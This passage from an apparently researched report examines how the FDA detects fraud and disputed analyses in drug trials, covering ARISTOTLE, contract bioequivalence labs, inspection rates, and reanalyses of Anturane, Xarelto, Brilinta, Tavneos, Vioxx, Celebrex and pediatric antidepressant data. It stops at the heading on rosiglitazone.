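ARISTOTLE was a trial of about 18,000 patients that compared apixaban (Eliquis), a blood thinner from Bristol-Myers Squibb and Pfizer, with the older drug warfarin. Before the FDA inspected a Shanghai site with 35 patients, a Bristol-Myers Squibb manager and an employee of PPD, again the contractor, altered source records to hide violations. The cover-up involved four unreported possible side effects, three others reported late, and three missing patient outcomes, according to The Hospitalist. Some records also disappeared before the inspectors came. The company fired both employees.

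The employees had also worked at other sites, and the FDA came to doubt the data from 24 of the 36 sites in China. It extended its review by three months and ran the analysis several ways. For most of the trial's results, leaving sites out made little difference, and reviewers concluded that the misconduct had not substantially changed the findings, NEJM (2013) reported. The claim that apixaban reduced deaths was more fragile:

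| Data included | Is the reduction in deaths statistically significant? |
|---|---|
| All sites | Yes, barely |
| All except the Shanghai site | No |
| All except the 24 suspect sites | Yes, at the 0.05 level |

Removing one bad site made the result nonsignificant, and removing 24 made it significant again. A p-value this close to 0.05 can cross that threshold when one or two deaths are excluded, as in the heart-drug example. Leaving out the Shanghai site presumably reduced apixaban's advantage slightly, and leaving out the others restored it.

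The FDA's inspection office recommended excluding all 24 sites, but the label gave the result from the full data, at least until August 2014, Seife found. The agency limited the claim by describing the result on deaths in the label's clinical studies section and leaving it out of the approved use, according to Citeline's *“Marginal” Mortality Benefit Belongs In Eliquis’ Label, But Not The Indication Statement*. One FDA analyst wanted the agency to do more, complaining that it had "approved drugs ignoring similar data quality issues".

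According to The Rheumatologist, Pfizer and Bristol-Myers Squibb later said the FDA's own analysis had confirmed that the incident did not affect the trial's results. That is fair for the main findings, but not for the death result, which depended on which sites the FDA included.

### One laboratory, a hundred drugs

A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually does not have to repeat the original trials. Instead, it can run a bioequivalence study, in which a small group of volunteers takes both the generic and the original, to show that the drug levels in their blood are close enough. Contract laboratories run many of these studies, so one dishonest laboratory can affect far more drugs than one dishonest doctor.

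Cetero Research was such a contractor. The FDA had approved about 100 drugs, 81 of them generics, based at least partly on tainted tests from Cetero's Houston laboratory, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. One was an ibuprofen capsule that a large grocery chain sold for months before the FDA received assurance that it was safe. The other drugs were new medicines, for which the agency said Cetero's tests had rarely been crucial. A generic may still be good despite a tainted test, but patients lack the evidence that it is.

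More recently, FDA staff analyzing studies by Synapse Labs, in Pune, India, noticed unexplained anomalies in the data that indicated falsification. Synapse had run the studies for several companies' applications, and in June 2024 the agency told companies that they had to repeat them. European regulators had acted first, according to Citeline's *US FDA Deems Synapse’s Clinical Trials ‘Unacceptable’*.

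The FDA holds data from many companies, so it can notice when volunteers in two companies' studies have almost identical blood-level curves. Neither company could see this from its own data. Reanalysis can therefore expose a laboratory that reuses fabricated data, but it would not help much against a doctor who fabricates 15 patients in a single trial.

Laboratories can also cheat with real blood, for example by swapping samples. The FDA suspected this in a study of a generic version of rivaroxaban, another blood thinner. The study might have failed without the results from its last group of volunteers. *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO* (2025) reports that researchers retested the stored samples and found possible patterns of misconduct. Analyzing the submitted numbers could not have settled the question, because they might have been accurate measurements of swapped samples.

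More than 100 generic applications, and perhaps 200, lost their rating as substitutes for the original drug because of suspect data from two contractors, Synchron and Panexcell, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*. *FDA uncovers ‘significant’ data integrity concerns at Indian CRO* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the FDA told companies to repeat studies done by a fourth Indian contractor, Raptim Research, which it suspected of falsification. In fiscal 2024, 64 of the agency's 137 inspections of bioequivalence studies found violations (47 percent), compared with 125 of 609 inspections of clinical investigators (21 percent). All but one of the 64 received the middle grade.

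### How many sites the FDA inspects

In 2007 the HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1 percent of clinical trial sites from fiscal 2000 to 2005. The agency had no list of trials, so the office had to build the estimate from parts:

- The FDA received 15,268 applications to begin testing drugs, biological products or medical devices in people.
- A sample of 107 trials in a public registry had an average of 23 sites each, which implies about 350,000 sites.
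- The FDA had made 2,855 inspections, or 0.8 percent of that number.

The average number of sites could plausibly have been between 15 and 31, which puts the share between 0.6 and 1.25 percent. A bigger problem is that the 350,000 include sites in early trials and in trials of products that never reached the market. Three-quarters of the inspections were a routine type that mostly checks finished trials, often to verify data in a marketing application. Inspectors must have visited more than 1 percent of the sites in trials that decide approvals, but the office did not estimate that share.

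The FDA inspected investigators 609 times in fiscal 2024, more than the yearly average of 476 in the inspector general's count, though the two counts cover slightly different things. If there were still about 58,000 new sites a year, 609 would again be about 1 percent. The FDA did 1,076 inspections of all types in fiscal 2024. The total passed 1,000 again in fiscal 2025, according to *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, a review by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

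The FDA's 2024 figures on investigator inspections combine domestic and foreign visits, so they do not show how often inspectors go abroad. The inspector general examined foreign sites again in a 2010 report and found little oversight of them. Trials in Central and South America averaged about 130 patients per site, compared with fewer than 40 in Western Europe, according to Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites*. Fraud at a larger site would do more damage to a trial's result than fraud at a smaller one.

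### What the journals leave out

Doctors mostly learn about trials from medical journals, which rarely mention what inspectors found. Seife, of New York University's journalism institute, collected documents on 421 inspections that received the worst grade. The inspections covered about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much of the documents that he could identify only 101. He could link specific violations to 57 published trials. The FDA had cited researchers in 22 of these for falsification or submitting false information.

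The 57 trials led to 78 journal articles, three of which mentioned the violations. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, so timing does not explain the omissions. In one chemotherapy trial, a researcher falsified lab results to hide a patient's failing kidneys and liver, and the first dose killed the patient. The researcher went to prison for fraud and criminally negligent homicide. None of the articles from that trial mentions any of this.

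Seife could use only the documents he could find and decipher, so his 4 percent is not an estimate for all trials. Some authors may also have dropped the bad data without saying so, but readers could not have known this. The Rheumatologist reported that, four years later, Seife knew of no journal that had retracted any of the articles or warned its readers.

### Is a small, targeted sample enough?

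When the inspector general published the 1 percent figure, the FDA answered that it should choose inspections by risk rather than commit to a fixed percentage. For a drug's main result, this is a good argument. A single site can overturn the result only if it is large or its patients did unusually well on the drug, and the reviewer can see both in the data. Inspectors who visit four of the migraine trial's 40 clinics at random have a 10 percent chance of reaching clinic 12, but they are certain to reach it if they visit the four with the most influence on the result.

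The FDA also seems to find problems when it targets sites for inspection. All ten of the high-enrolling Ketek sites had serious problems. In RECORD 4, a trial of rivaroxaban after orthopedic surgery, eight of 16 site inspections received the worst grade, and the FDA judged the whole study unreliable.

The argument is much weaker for side effects. A reviewer has no reason to send inspectors to a clinic with average enrollment and results, but that clinic could be concealing a liver failure, and one more liver failure can matter a great deal. The argument is also weaker when the same people work at many sites. Nobody would have picked the Shanghai site for its influence on an 18,000-patient trial, but its staff turned out to have worked across much of the trial in China.

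Because the FDA targets its inspections, it also cannot tell how common serious misconduct is. In 2024, 15 of 609 inspections received the worst grade, which could mean that serious misconduct is rare or that the agency is visiting the wrong clinics. Only a random sample could show which is true. If inspectors visited 300 randomly chosen sites and found no serious violations, the FDA could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of sites had any that an inspector would detect. Spread over five years, that would take 60 visits a year, about a tenth of the current number. In 2007, the agency's device center already listed "probability sampling" among its reasons for an inspection.

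## Reanalyses that changed a finding of benefit

Even when inspectors establish that a trial's records are genuine, people can count those records in different ways. In the four trials below, FDA staff objected to how the company or its investigators had arrived at the published result, though they mostly accepted that the patients existed and had taken their pills.

### Sulfinpyrazone and the excluded deaths

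Sulfinpyrazone (Anturane) is a gout drug that also makes blood platelets less likely to form clots. In the 1970s its maker, Ciba-Geigy, sponsored the Anturane Reinfarction Trial to test whether the drug reduced deaths after a heart attack. The double-blind trial randomly assigned 1,629 patients in the United States and Canada to the drug or a placebo about a month after their heart attacks.

In 1978 the investigators reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that sulfinpyrazone had roughly halved the rate of cardiac deaths. In a second paper there in 1980, with longer follow-up, they emphasized sudden death, which they said the drug had cut by 74 percent in the first six months of treatment.

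The FDA refused to approve the new use. Robert Temple, a physician at the agency, and Gordon Pledger, a statistician there, gave the reasons in the same journal in *The FDA's Critique of the Anturane Reinfarction Trial* (1980). One was that the investigators had dropped 71 patients from the analysis after deciding that they should never have entered the trial. The numbers dropped from each group were similar, but the numbers of deaths were not:

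| Deaths from any cause | Sulfinpyrazone | Placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the investigators kept | 64 of 775 (8.3%) | 85 of 783 (10.9%) | about 0.08 |
| Patients they dropped | 10 of 38 (26.3%) | 4 of 33 (12.1%) | |
| Everyone randomized | 74 of 813 (9.1%) | 89 of 816 (10.9%) | about 0.2 |

Dropping 4 percent of the patients widened the gap between the groups from 15 deaths to 21. The investigators may have had a sound reason for each exclusion, but they made these decisions after patients had died. They also left out deaths that occurred more than seven days after a patient stopped treatment, which can make a drug look better than it is if the sickest patients stop taking it.

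Total deaths did not differ significantly even in the investigators' analysis, so their case for the drug depended on the causes of death. Temple and Pledger compared the assigned causes with the patients' records and found the classification unreliable. Similar deaths had received different labels, the labels did not always follow the trial's definitions, and the errors tended to favor sulfinpyrazone. If a drug appears to prevent sudden deaths but hardly changes the total, the apparent benefit may come only from how the deaths were classified. The focus on the first six months was also suspect, because the investigators chose that period after seeing the data.

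The investigators asked outside experts to reclassify the deaths without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and reported in 1982 that the early reduction in sudden death remained. This addressed the complaint about biased labels, but not the complaint that the investigators had picked the category and the period afterwards. The FDA never approved the drug for heart attack survivors.

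### Rivaroxaban and the patients who left

ATLAS ACS 2-TIMI 51 tested the blood thinner rivaroxaban (Xarelto) in people with acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or the unstable chest pain that can precede one. The trial randomized 15,526 patients, according to Cardiovascular Business' *ATLAS ACS trial in hot seat at FDA panel*. They took one of two doses of rivaroxaban or a placebo, along with aspirin and usually a second anti-clotting drug. The primary endpoint combined cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke.

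The investigators reported a clear benefit in 2011. Over two years, an estimated 8.9 percent of patients on rivaroxaban had one of these events, compared with 10.7 percent on placebo (hazard ratio 0.84). The lower dose also appeared to reduce deaths. Like other blood thinners, rivaroxaban caused more major bleeding.

FDA reviewers disagreed about this result. The main clinical and statistical reviews supported approval, NEJM reported, but the medical team leader, Thomas Marciniak, wrote a memo against it. The problem was that follow-up data were missing for about 12 percent of patients, according to Gaffney (2012), in *Reviewers Express Doubts in Advance of Xarelto Review*. Many had withdrawn their consent, and the company did not know whether some were still alive, according to The Hospitalist's *Rivaroxaban's ACS Claim Faces Data Quality Hurdle*.

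About 1,860 of the 15,526 patients (12%) were missing, and about 1,240 of them would have been on rivaroxaban, because two of the three groups took it. The published analysis counted 626 events among 10,229 patients on rivaroxaban and 376 among 5,113 on placebo. About 40 more events on rivaroxaban would have pushed the p-value above 0.05. By this rough tipping-point calculation, the trial would have failed if the missing rivaroxaban patients had events about 3 percentage points more often than the missing placebo patients.

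A difference that large is believable, because people who bleed are more likely to quit a blood thinner and also more likely to have a heart attack or die afterwards. Marciniak also objected to when the company stopped counting patients and how it classified deaths after patients withdrew consent, which he thought might have overstated the benefit. "We cannot have confidence that the claimed mortality benefits are real," he said, according to MDedge.

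In May 2012 the company's experts presented the trial to an advisory committee as robustly positive, and Marciniak told the members that it was unreliable. Several members, including the cardiologists Steven Nissen and Sanjay Kaul, largely agreed with him, NEJM reported, and the committee voted 6 to 4 against approval. The FDA turned the drug down for this use the next month.

Johnson & Johnson then tried to trace the patients who had left the trial. Committee members later called the effort "heroic", but the recovered information added little to the main result and slightly worsened the result on deaths, according to Citeline's *Recapturing Missing Vital Status Not Enough To Rescue Xarelto ACS Claim*. The search was limited because it is much harder to learn years later whether someone had a small heart attack than whether they are alive.

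The FDA refused approval a second time in March 2013, and the company restated its confidence in the trial, NEJM reported. This time the agency judged the risk of bleeding too great, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Advisory Panel Votes Against Approving Rivaroxaban for Patients With ACS* (2014). The missing data matter here because they make the benefit uncertain, and an uncertain benefit cannot justify much bleeding. The committee considered the drug again in January 2014 and voted 10 to 0 against approval, with one abstention, NEJM reported. The FDA then refused for a third time.

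### Ticagrelor and the American patients

PLATO compared AstraZeneca's anticlotting drug ticagrelor (Brilinta) with an older drug, clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients with acute coronary syndrome in 43 countries. The primary endpoint was the same combination as in ATLAS. After a year, 9.8 percent of the patients on ticagrelor had had an event, compared with 11.7 percent on clopidogrel (p < 0.001). There were 399 deaths on ticagrelor and 506 on clopidogrel.

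Unlike patients in the trial as a whole, the 1,413 American patients had more events on ticagrelor (12.6 percent) than on clopidogrel (10.1 percent). The hazard ratio was 1.27, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.75, so the American data alone could not show that ticagrelor was worse. But a difference this large between one country and the rest of the trial would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. A few unusual results are expected among 43 countries, but this one was awkward for the FDA because it came from the United States.

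AstraZeneca and the investigators examined dozens of possible explanations, and only aspirin dose accounted for much of the difference. More than half of the American patients took at least 300 milligrams of aspirin a day, compared with about 2 percent elsewhere. Ticagrelor looked better than clopidogrel among patients on low-dose aspirin, even in the United States, and worse among those on high doses. This subgroup analysis was unplanned, and such findings normally need to be confirmed in another trial. Aspirin doses were also not randomly assigned, so the patients on high doses may have differed in other ways.

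The other argument was about how events were counted. MDedge reported that Marciniak, who had reviewed PLATO before ATLAS, told an advisory committee in July 2010 that the company had not adequately followed up endpoints or established which patients were still alive. Outside critics, notably the cardiologist Victor Serebruany, focused on the adjudication committee. By their count, doctors at the trial sites had reported 504 heart attacks on ticagrelor and 548 on clopidogrel, while the adjudicators' totals were 504 and 593. The adjudicators' rulings had doubled the gap from 44 to 89, making it statistically significant.

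This weakens the claim about heart attacks, but it does not explain the gap of 107 deaths, because a committee's rulings do not change whether a patient died. If that gap is an error, it must have come from missing patients or false records.

The 2010 committee voted 7 to 1 for approval. In December the FDA asked AstraZeneca for more analyses of PLATO but did not require a new trial, and it approved ticagrelor in July 2011. The label carried a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, against maintenance aspirin doses above 100 milligrams a day. The agency had in effect accepted both the overall result and the aspirin explanation. If that explanation is wrong, the warning does little harm, since low doses of aspirin cause less bleeding anyway, but American patients would be taking a drug that showed no benefit among the Americans in PLATO.

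The dispute resumed in December 2024, when Peter Doshi, a BMJ editor, published an investigation in the journal that again questioned the trial's follow-up and event counting and the company's role in monitoring sites. In June 2025 a second BMJ investigation reported inaccuracies in two smaller studies of how ticagrelor affects platelets, including readings missing from the data the FDA had received. Those studies matter for understanding how the drug works but have no direct bearing on the deaths in PLATO. AstraZeneca has stood by PLATO. When the Justice Department closed its investigation of the trial in 2014 without taking action, the company said it had always been confident in the trial's integrity.

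### Avacopan and the nine patients

In the most thoroughly documented recent case, the FDA accepted and later rejected a result for avacopan (Tavneos), a drug for ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels. The agency explained its change of mind in *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026), and Amgen (2026), which now owns the drug, replied at length in July.

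Patients with the disease usually take steroids such as prednisone, which cause serious harm over time. ChemoCentryx, which Amgen bought in 2022, ran a trial called ADVOCATE to test whether avacopan worked as well or better. The trial randomized 331 patients to avacopan or a tapering course of prednisone, along with other drugs that suppress the immune system. A blinded committee decided whether each patient was in remission, which required no sign of active disease and no steroids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. The primary endpoints were remission at week 26 and sustained remission at week 52.

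The company's contractor locked the database on November 5, 2019, and revealed the treatment groups to a few people at ChemoCentryx. Avacopan was ahead at week 52, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two company employees who could see the groups then chose nine patients and sent their cases back to the committee's chair, who still did not know which treatment each patient had received. The chair changed five avacopan patients to sustained remission. Three of the nine were on prednisone, but the new rulings on them affected only the week 26 results. The company locked the database again on November 20 and reran the analysis, and the week 52 difference was then significant.

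| Sustained remission at week 52 | Avacopan | Prednisone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lock, November 5, 2019 | 104 of 166 (62.7%) | 90 of 164 (54.9%) | 0.10 |
| Second lock, after the nine cases | 109 of 166 (65.7%) | 90 of 164 (54.9%) | 0.013 |
| New review of all patients, 2026 | 102 of 166 (61.4%) | 86 of 164 (52.4%) | 0.056 |

ChemoCentryx sent the FDA only the second result, and the agency approved avacopan in October 2021. Even with that result, the review team had not recommended approval, and an 18-member advisory committee had split. The division director favored approval anyway, partly because patients with this rare disease needed more options. According to the FDA, the director would not have favored approval if the first result had been known.

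Reanalysis could not have caught this because the datasets already contained the new rulings. A statistician who rebuilt the result from them would have got 0.013 again. In December 2020, the FDA's reviewers asked when the company had finalized its analysis plan and when it had unblinded the data. The company gave the November 20 lock and omitted the earlier one. The facts emerged in an expert report that the plaintiffs in a shareholder lawsuit filed in May 2025, and Amgen confirmed the main points to the FDA that August. Amgen says the trial's files documented the changes, so an inspector who had gone through the committee's forms might have found them.

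Amgen argues that the changes corrected errors. It says the committee had marked some patients as failures for taking steroids, although the steroids were for something other than vasculitis, which the protocol allowed, and that one error was a data entry mistake. It also says that a plan signed before the unblinding provided for a quality check, and that the chair was blinded to treatment. The FDA replies that the committee's charter did not allow new rulings after the database lock, and that the company had plenty of chances to fix errors before then. One of the two employees had listed an avacopan patient as a non-responder at a blinded meeting in October, then took the opposite view after the unblinding.

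The FDA has the stronger case, even if most of the corrections were right. The agency concluded that the two employees had looked mainly at patients whom a correction could move into remission. Such a search finds only mistakes that hurt the drug and misses those that helped it. The 2026 review, which Amgen commissioned from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, suggests that there were mistakes of both kinds. Its panel reassessed every patient without knowing who had received which treatment. It agreed with four of the five changes at week 52 but found fewer remissions in both groups than the company had reported.

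Amgen emphasizes that the Duke panel and the earlier committee agreed on 92.7 percent of patients at week 52. That is good agreement for this kind of judgment, but they still disagreed on about 24 patients, and reclassifying five had been enough to turn a failed trial into a successful one. Amgen also presents an analysis that leaves out those five patients, with a p-value of 0.026. The five were failures in the original count, so leaving them out removes failures only from the avacopan group. This has the same effect as the exclusions in the Anturane trial.

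The FDA and Amgen also disagree about whether a new review can count. The FDA says that each further analysis adds another chance of a false positive and that nothing can now repair the trial. Amgen's statistical expert says that judging the same endpoint again is not a new test. The FDA's position seems too strict for a blinded review of every patient, though a company that could order a new review whenever it lost would clearly have an advantage. The dispute matters less because the new result also missed the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

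Amgen now relies more on the finding that avacopan was not much worse than prednisone, which holds in every version of the analysis. It argues that this finding is valuable because patients on avacopan took far less steroid. But many patients in both groups took steroids from outside the study, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The FDA has also counted 76 cases of liver injury that were possibly or probably due to the drug, eight of them fatal, and it sees no proven benefit to weigh against these harms.

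The FDA asked Amgen to withdraw avacopan voluntarily in January 2026, and Amgen declined (Rheum Live, 2026). The FDA formally proposed withdrawing approval in April. In June, the New England Journal of Medicine retracted the trial's 2021 report (Fierce Pharma, *Medical journal retracts Tavneos pivotal study article, complicating Amgen’s defense effort*). The European Union revoked its authorization in August (Kansteiner, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*, 2026). Canada is removing the drug but will supply existing patients until May 2027, according to Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*. In the United States, the drug stays on sale until Amgen removes it or the FDA commissioner orders it off the market (FDA, *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*, 2026). Amgen has asked for a ruling in its favor or a hearing before an advisory committee.

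### Which verdicts held up

The main problem with the Anturane trial was which patients were counted, and the simple remedy is to analyze every patient assigned to a treatment group. Later evidence supports the FDA's refusal. An Italian trial of 727 heart attack survivors, published in 1982, found fewer repeat heart attacks on sulfinpyrazone but no fewer deaths. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on survival, but nobody confirmed the dramatic reduction in sudden death, and the drug did not become a standard treatment.

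The problem in ATLAS was what the analysis assumed about missing patients, and in this case later evidence favors the drug. In COMPASS, a trial of 27,395 people with stable artery disease published in 2017, the lower ATLAS dose of rivaroxaban plus aspirin reduced the combined endpoint from 5.4 percent to 4.1 percent. The FDA approved that use in 2018. COMPASS does not prove that the ATLAS result was right, because its patients had not had a heart attack in the preceding weeks and most were not taking a second anti-clotting drug. But it makes it more likely that ATLAS detected a real effect. The FDA could still be correct that ATLAS had not demonstrated one, and better follow-up might have given the company its approval years earlier.

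The results for PLATO and avacopan depended on which events were counted, as did the Anturane claim about sudden death. Later evidence on PLATO is mixed. Two trials in East Asia, each with about 800 patients, found more bleeding on ticagrelor than on clopidogrel and no fewer heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. A 2020 comparison of more than 60,000 patients' records from the United States and South Korea also found no advantage for ticagrelor in preventing such events. The trials were too small to overturn PLATO, and doctors may have given ticagrelor to sicker patients in the records comparison. Nobody has repeated PLATO at full size, and no trial appears to have tested the aspirin explanation by randomizing ticagrelor patients to high or low doses of aspirin.

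There is no comparable evidence for avacopan yet. When the FDA approved the drug, it required another study, mainly to examine safety. That study is also testing whether the drug works, and it had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients as of the company's most recent annual report.

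## Reanalyses that changed a finding of safety

A company has to prove that its drug works, so reviewers' doubts about the data on rivaroxaban and avacopan counted against those drugs. Doubts about side effects, however, often help the drug. If a company reports that heart attacks did not increase significantly, many doctors will conclude that the drug is safe for the heart, although the trial may have had too few heart attacks to show an increase.

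Most trials have too few patients to detect an increase in a serious harm. Companies enroll as many patients as they need to show a benefit, and serious harms are usually much rarer than benefits. The hypothetical migraine trial had 200 patients in each group, which is roughly enough to detect a rise in the response rate from 40 to 53 percent. If 1 percent of patients have a heart attack each year and a drug raises this to 1.5 percent, a one-year trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. In the 12-week migraine trial, about one heart attack would be expected across both groups.

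The count also depends on how doctors diagnose each event. Careless diagnosis tends to hide differences in side effects between groups, which can make a harmful drug look safe.

### Rofecoxib and the three missing heart attacks

Rofecoxib (Vioxx) was a Merck painkiller from a class called COX-2 inhibitors. Older anti-inflammatory drugs such as naproxen and ibuprofen can cause bleeding ulcers, and companies hoped the new class would relieve pain without harming the stomach. The FDA approved rofecoxib in 1999. The agency's medical reviewers had seen too few heart problems to draw meaningful conclusions about the drug's cardiovascular risk, according to Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*.

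Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. It randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib dose was twice the highest that the FDA had approved for long-term use. The FDA's statistician, Li, in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, set out the results:

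| Patients with at least one event | Rofecoxib (4,047) | Naproxen (4,029) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ulcer, perforation or bleed | 56 | 121 | 0.46 |
| Complicated cases only | 16 | 37 | 0.43 |
| Confirmed serious clotting event, such as a heart attack | 45 | 19 | 2.37 |
| Any cardiovascular event the doctor called serious | 111 | 50 | 2.22 |

Merck analyzed the clotting events that an adjudication committee had confirmed. For the last row, Li used the adverse event datasets to count every cardiovascular event that a doctor had called serious. The relative risk was about the same, so the committee's rulings had not created the difference. The benefit and the harm were also similar in size, with 21 fewer complicated stomach events and 26 more clotting events among patients on rofecoxib.

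Li also tested 12 planned safety measures, using a lenient threshold of 0.1 and no correction for multiple tests, because the aim was to find possible harms. Rofecoxib did worse on half of the measures. For example, 28 patients on rofecoxib quit because of high blood pressure, compared with 6 on naproxen.

The New England Journal of Medicine published the trial in November 2000. The paper gave heart attacks only as percentages and described the gap as a lower risk on naproxen. It also left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, later gave the counts both ways:

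| Heart attacks, rofecoxib v. naproxen | Without the three | With the three |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 17 v. 4 | 20 v. 4 |
| Patients whose heart risk called for aspirin | 8 v. 0 | 8 v. 0 |
| Everyone else | 9 v. 4 | 12 v. 4 |

Including the three missing heart attacks raised the overall relative risk only from 4.25 to 5. They mattered more for the paper's claim that the extra risk was confined to patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts. Those patients made up only 4 percent of the trial, so the claim reassured the other 96 percent, but all three missing heart attacks occurred in that larger group.

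Merck said that the three heart attacks had occurred after a cutoff date set in advance. Based on the editors' estimates, the paper's count omitted about 14 percent of the eventual follow-up on rofecoxib. Patients on the drug had heart attacks at about the same rate in that last period as before, so the three cases were not an unusual cluster. A cutoff is a good reason to leave late events out of the main analysis, but the paper could still have mentioned them. A Merck memo that emerged in a lawsuit showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known of the cases four and a half months before publication.

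Merck had given the FDA all 20 cases in August 2000, but the editors did not see the other three until the agency published its data in 2001. VIGOR had no placebo group, so even the correct count could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later said in an interview for PBS's *FDA's Dr. Janet Woodcock* that there was "very little evidence" for the naproxen theory. The FDA nevertheless settled for adding the results and a precaution to the label in April 2002.

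The APPROVe trial answered the question by comparing rofecoxib, at half the VIGOR dose, with placebo for up to three years. Rofecoxib roughly doubled the risk of serious cardiovascular events, according to *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, by two FDA officials (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005). Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

### Celecoxib after the first six months

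The maker of celecoxib (Celebrex), a rival COX-2 inhibitor, ran two trials, together called CLASS, with about 8,000 arthritis patients. One compared celecoxib with ibuprofen for up to 15 months, and the other with diclofenac, another older painkiller, for up to 12. In September 2000, a paper in JAMA combined the trials, reported only the first six months of results, and concluded that celecoxib caused fewer symptomatic ulcers and ulcer complications than the older drugs.

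The companies had planned something else, as Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002), in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, pointed out. The primary endpoint in the protocols was ulcer complications alone, meaning bleeding, perforation or obstruction. The company could claim an advantage only if celecoxib beat the older drugs combined and also each one separately. The FDA's medical officer, Witter (2000), in *Medical Officer Review*, gave the counts for the whole trial:

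| Patients with ulcer complications | Celecoxib (3,987) | Diclofenac (1,996) | Ibuprofen (1,985) | Both older drugs (3,981) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 11 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Whole trial | 17 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Whole trial, stricter definition | 17 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Celecoxib's advantage over the older drugs combined was not statistically significant even at six months (p = 0.09), and it had mostly disappeared by the end of the trial (p = 0.45). After the first six months, six complications occurred in patients taking celecoxib and one in patients taking the older drugs.

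The last row uses a stricter definition of bleeding, which also required a drop in hemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in blood) or low blood pressure. Witter's review describes each case, so a reader can see why an event met one definition but not the other. For example, a 73-year-old woman on diclofenac had black stools, fainted, and was found to have two small ulcers. Her hemoglobin had fallen only from 13.4 to 12.8, so her case counted as a bleed under the original definition but not under the stricter one. The stricter definition removed seven cases on the older drugs and none on celecoxib.

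The company argued that the later months were misleading because patients prone to ulcers had quit the older drugs early with stomach trouble, leaving patients who were less prone to them. This is plausible in principle, since only 57 percent of patients stayed on treatment for six months. But Jüni and colleagues replied that withdrawals had risen gradually, with no jump after six months, and that stomach complaints were not a proven warning of ulcer complications. The FDA had been particularly interested in the later months because it worried that blocking COX-2 might slow the healing of ulcers, which could cause complications after long use.

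The company had the full results when it submitted the paper but did not give them to JAMA. If it believed its explanation, it could have published the results from both periods and let readers judge.

CLASS also shows how a complete count can miss a harm. Serious heart problems were no more common on celecoxib than on ibuprofen or diclofenac, but those drugs may raise the risk too. In another trial, which compared celecoxib with placebo in people prone to colon polyps, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke was 2.5 at the lower dose and 3.4 at the higher one. A nearly identical trial found almost no increase. Jenkins and Seligman concluded that all anti-inflammatory painkillers probably carry some risk and proposed a boxed warning for all the prescription ones. A later trial, PRECISION, found no more heart risk on celecoxib than on naproxen or ibuprofen. But FDA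 reviewers complained that Pfizer, which by then owned celecoxib, had recorded too little about whether patients took their pills, according to Pink Sheet (2018).

### Deciding which events were suicidal

Companies that tested antidepressants in children in the 1990s and early 2000s did not plan to measure suicidal behavior. They learned of it only when a doctor reported it as an adverse event, and doctors and companies described similar events differently. One company filed suicidal behavior under "emotional lability". In another case, a company counted a patient slapping herself in the face as a suicide attempt.

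The FDA collected descriptions of more than 400 events from the companies and sent them to suicide experts convened by Columbia University. The experts did not know which patients had taken the drug. They sorted the events using one set of definitions, which separated suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts from accidents and from self-injury without any wish to die.

FDA staff then compared drug with placebo within each trial and combined the results. Patients on antidepressants were 1.95 times as likely as those on placebo to have suicidal thoughts or behavior, with a confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98. The rate was about 4 percent on the drugs and 2 percent on placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. Only one trial had a statistically significant result on its own, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 20.92, so a reviewer reading the trials one at a time would have found little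 evidence of the risk.

The blind recoding hardly changed the estimate. An earlier FDA analysis, based on the companies' labels, had found a ratio of about 1.9 for serious events. Some FDA officials had thought those labels too unreliable to act on, and the recoding removed that objection. In October 2004, the agency ordered a boxed warning on all antidepressants about suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and adolescents. By April 2007, it had extended the warning to everyone under 25, according to Pink Sheet's *Antidepressant pediatric risk re-examined* (2007). The FDA did not forbid doctors to prescribe the drugs to children, according to MDedge's *Antidepressants raise suicide risk, data show*.

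The experts could judge only events that someone had written down, a weakness that recoding cannot fix. Psychiatric Times explained that patients on the drugs may have had more chances to mention suicidal thoughts because they talked more or saw their doctors more often about other side effects. That could explain some of the extra reports of suicidal thoughts, but it explains suicide attempts less convincingly. To address this, the FDA recommended in 2010 that psychiatric trials ask every patient standard questions that match the Columbia categories, according to *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments*.

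The risk also has to be weighed against the benefit. NEJM Clinician's *Slightly increased risk for suicidal ideation with antidepressant use* reported that in a meta-analysis of 27 pediatric trials, 61 percent of depressed patients improved on antidepressants and 50 percent on placebo, with a wider gap for anxiety disorders. On these figures, about 11 more depressed children in 100 would improve on the drugs than on placebo, and about two more would have suicidal thoughts or behavior.

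### Rosiglitazone: a reanalysis and its reversal

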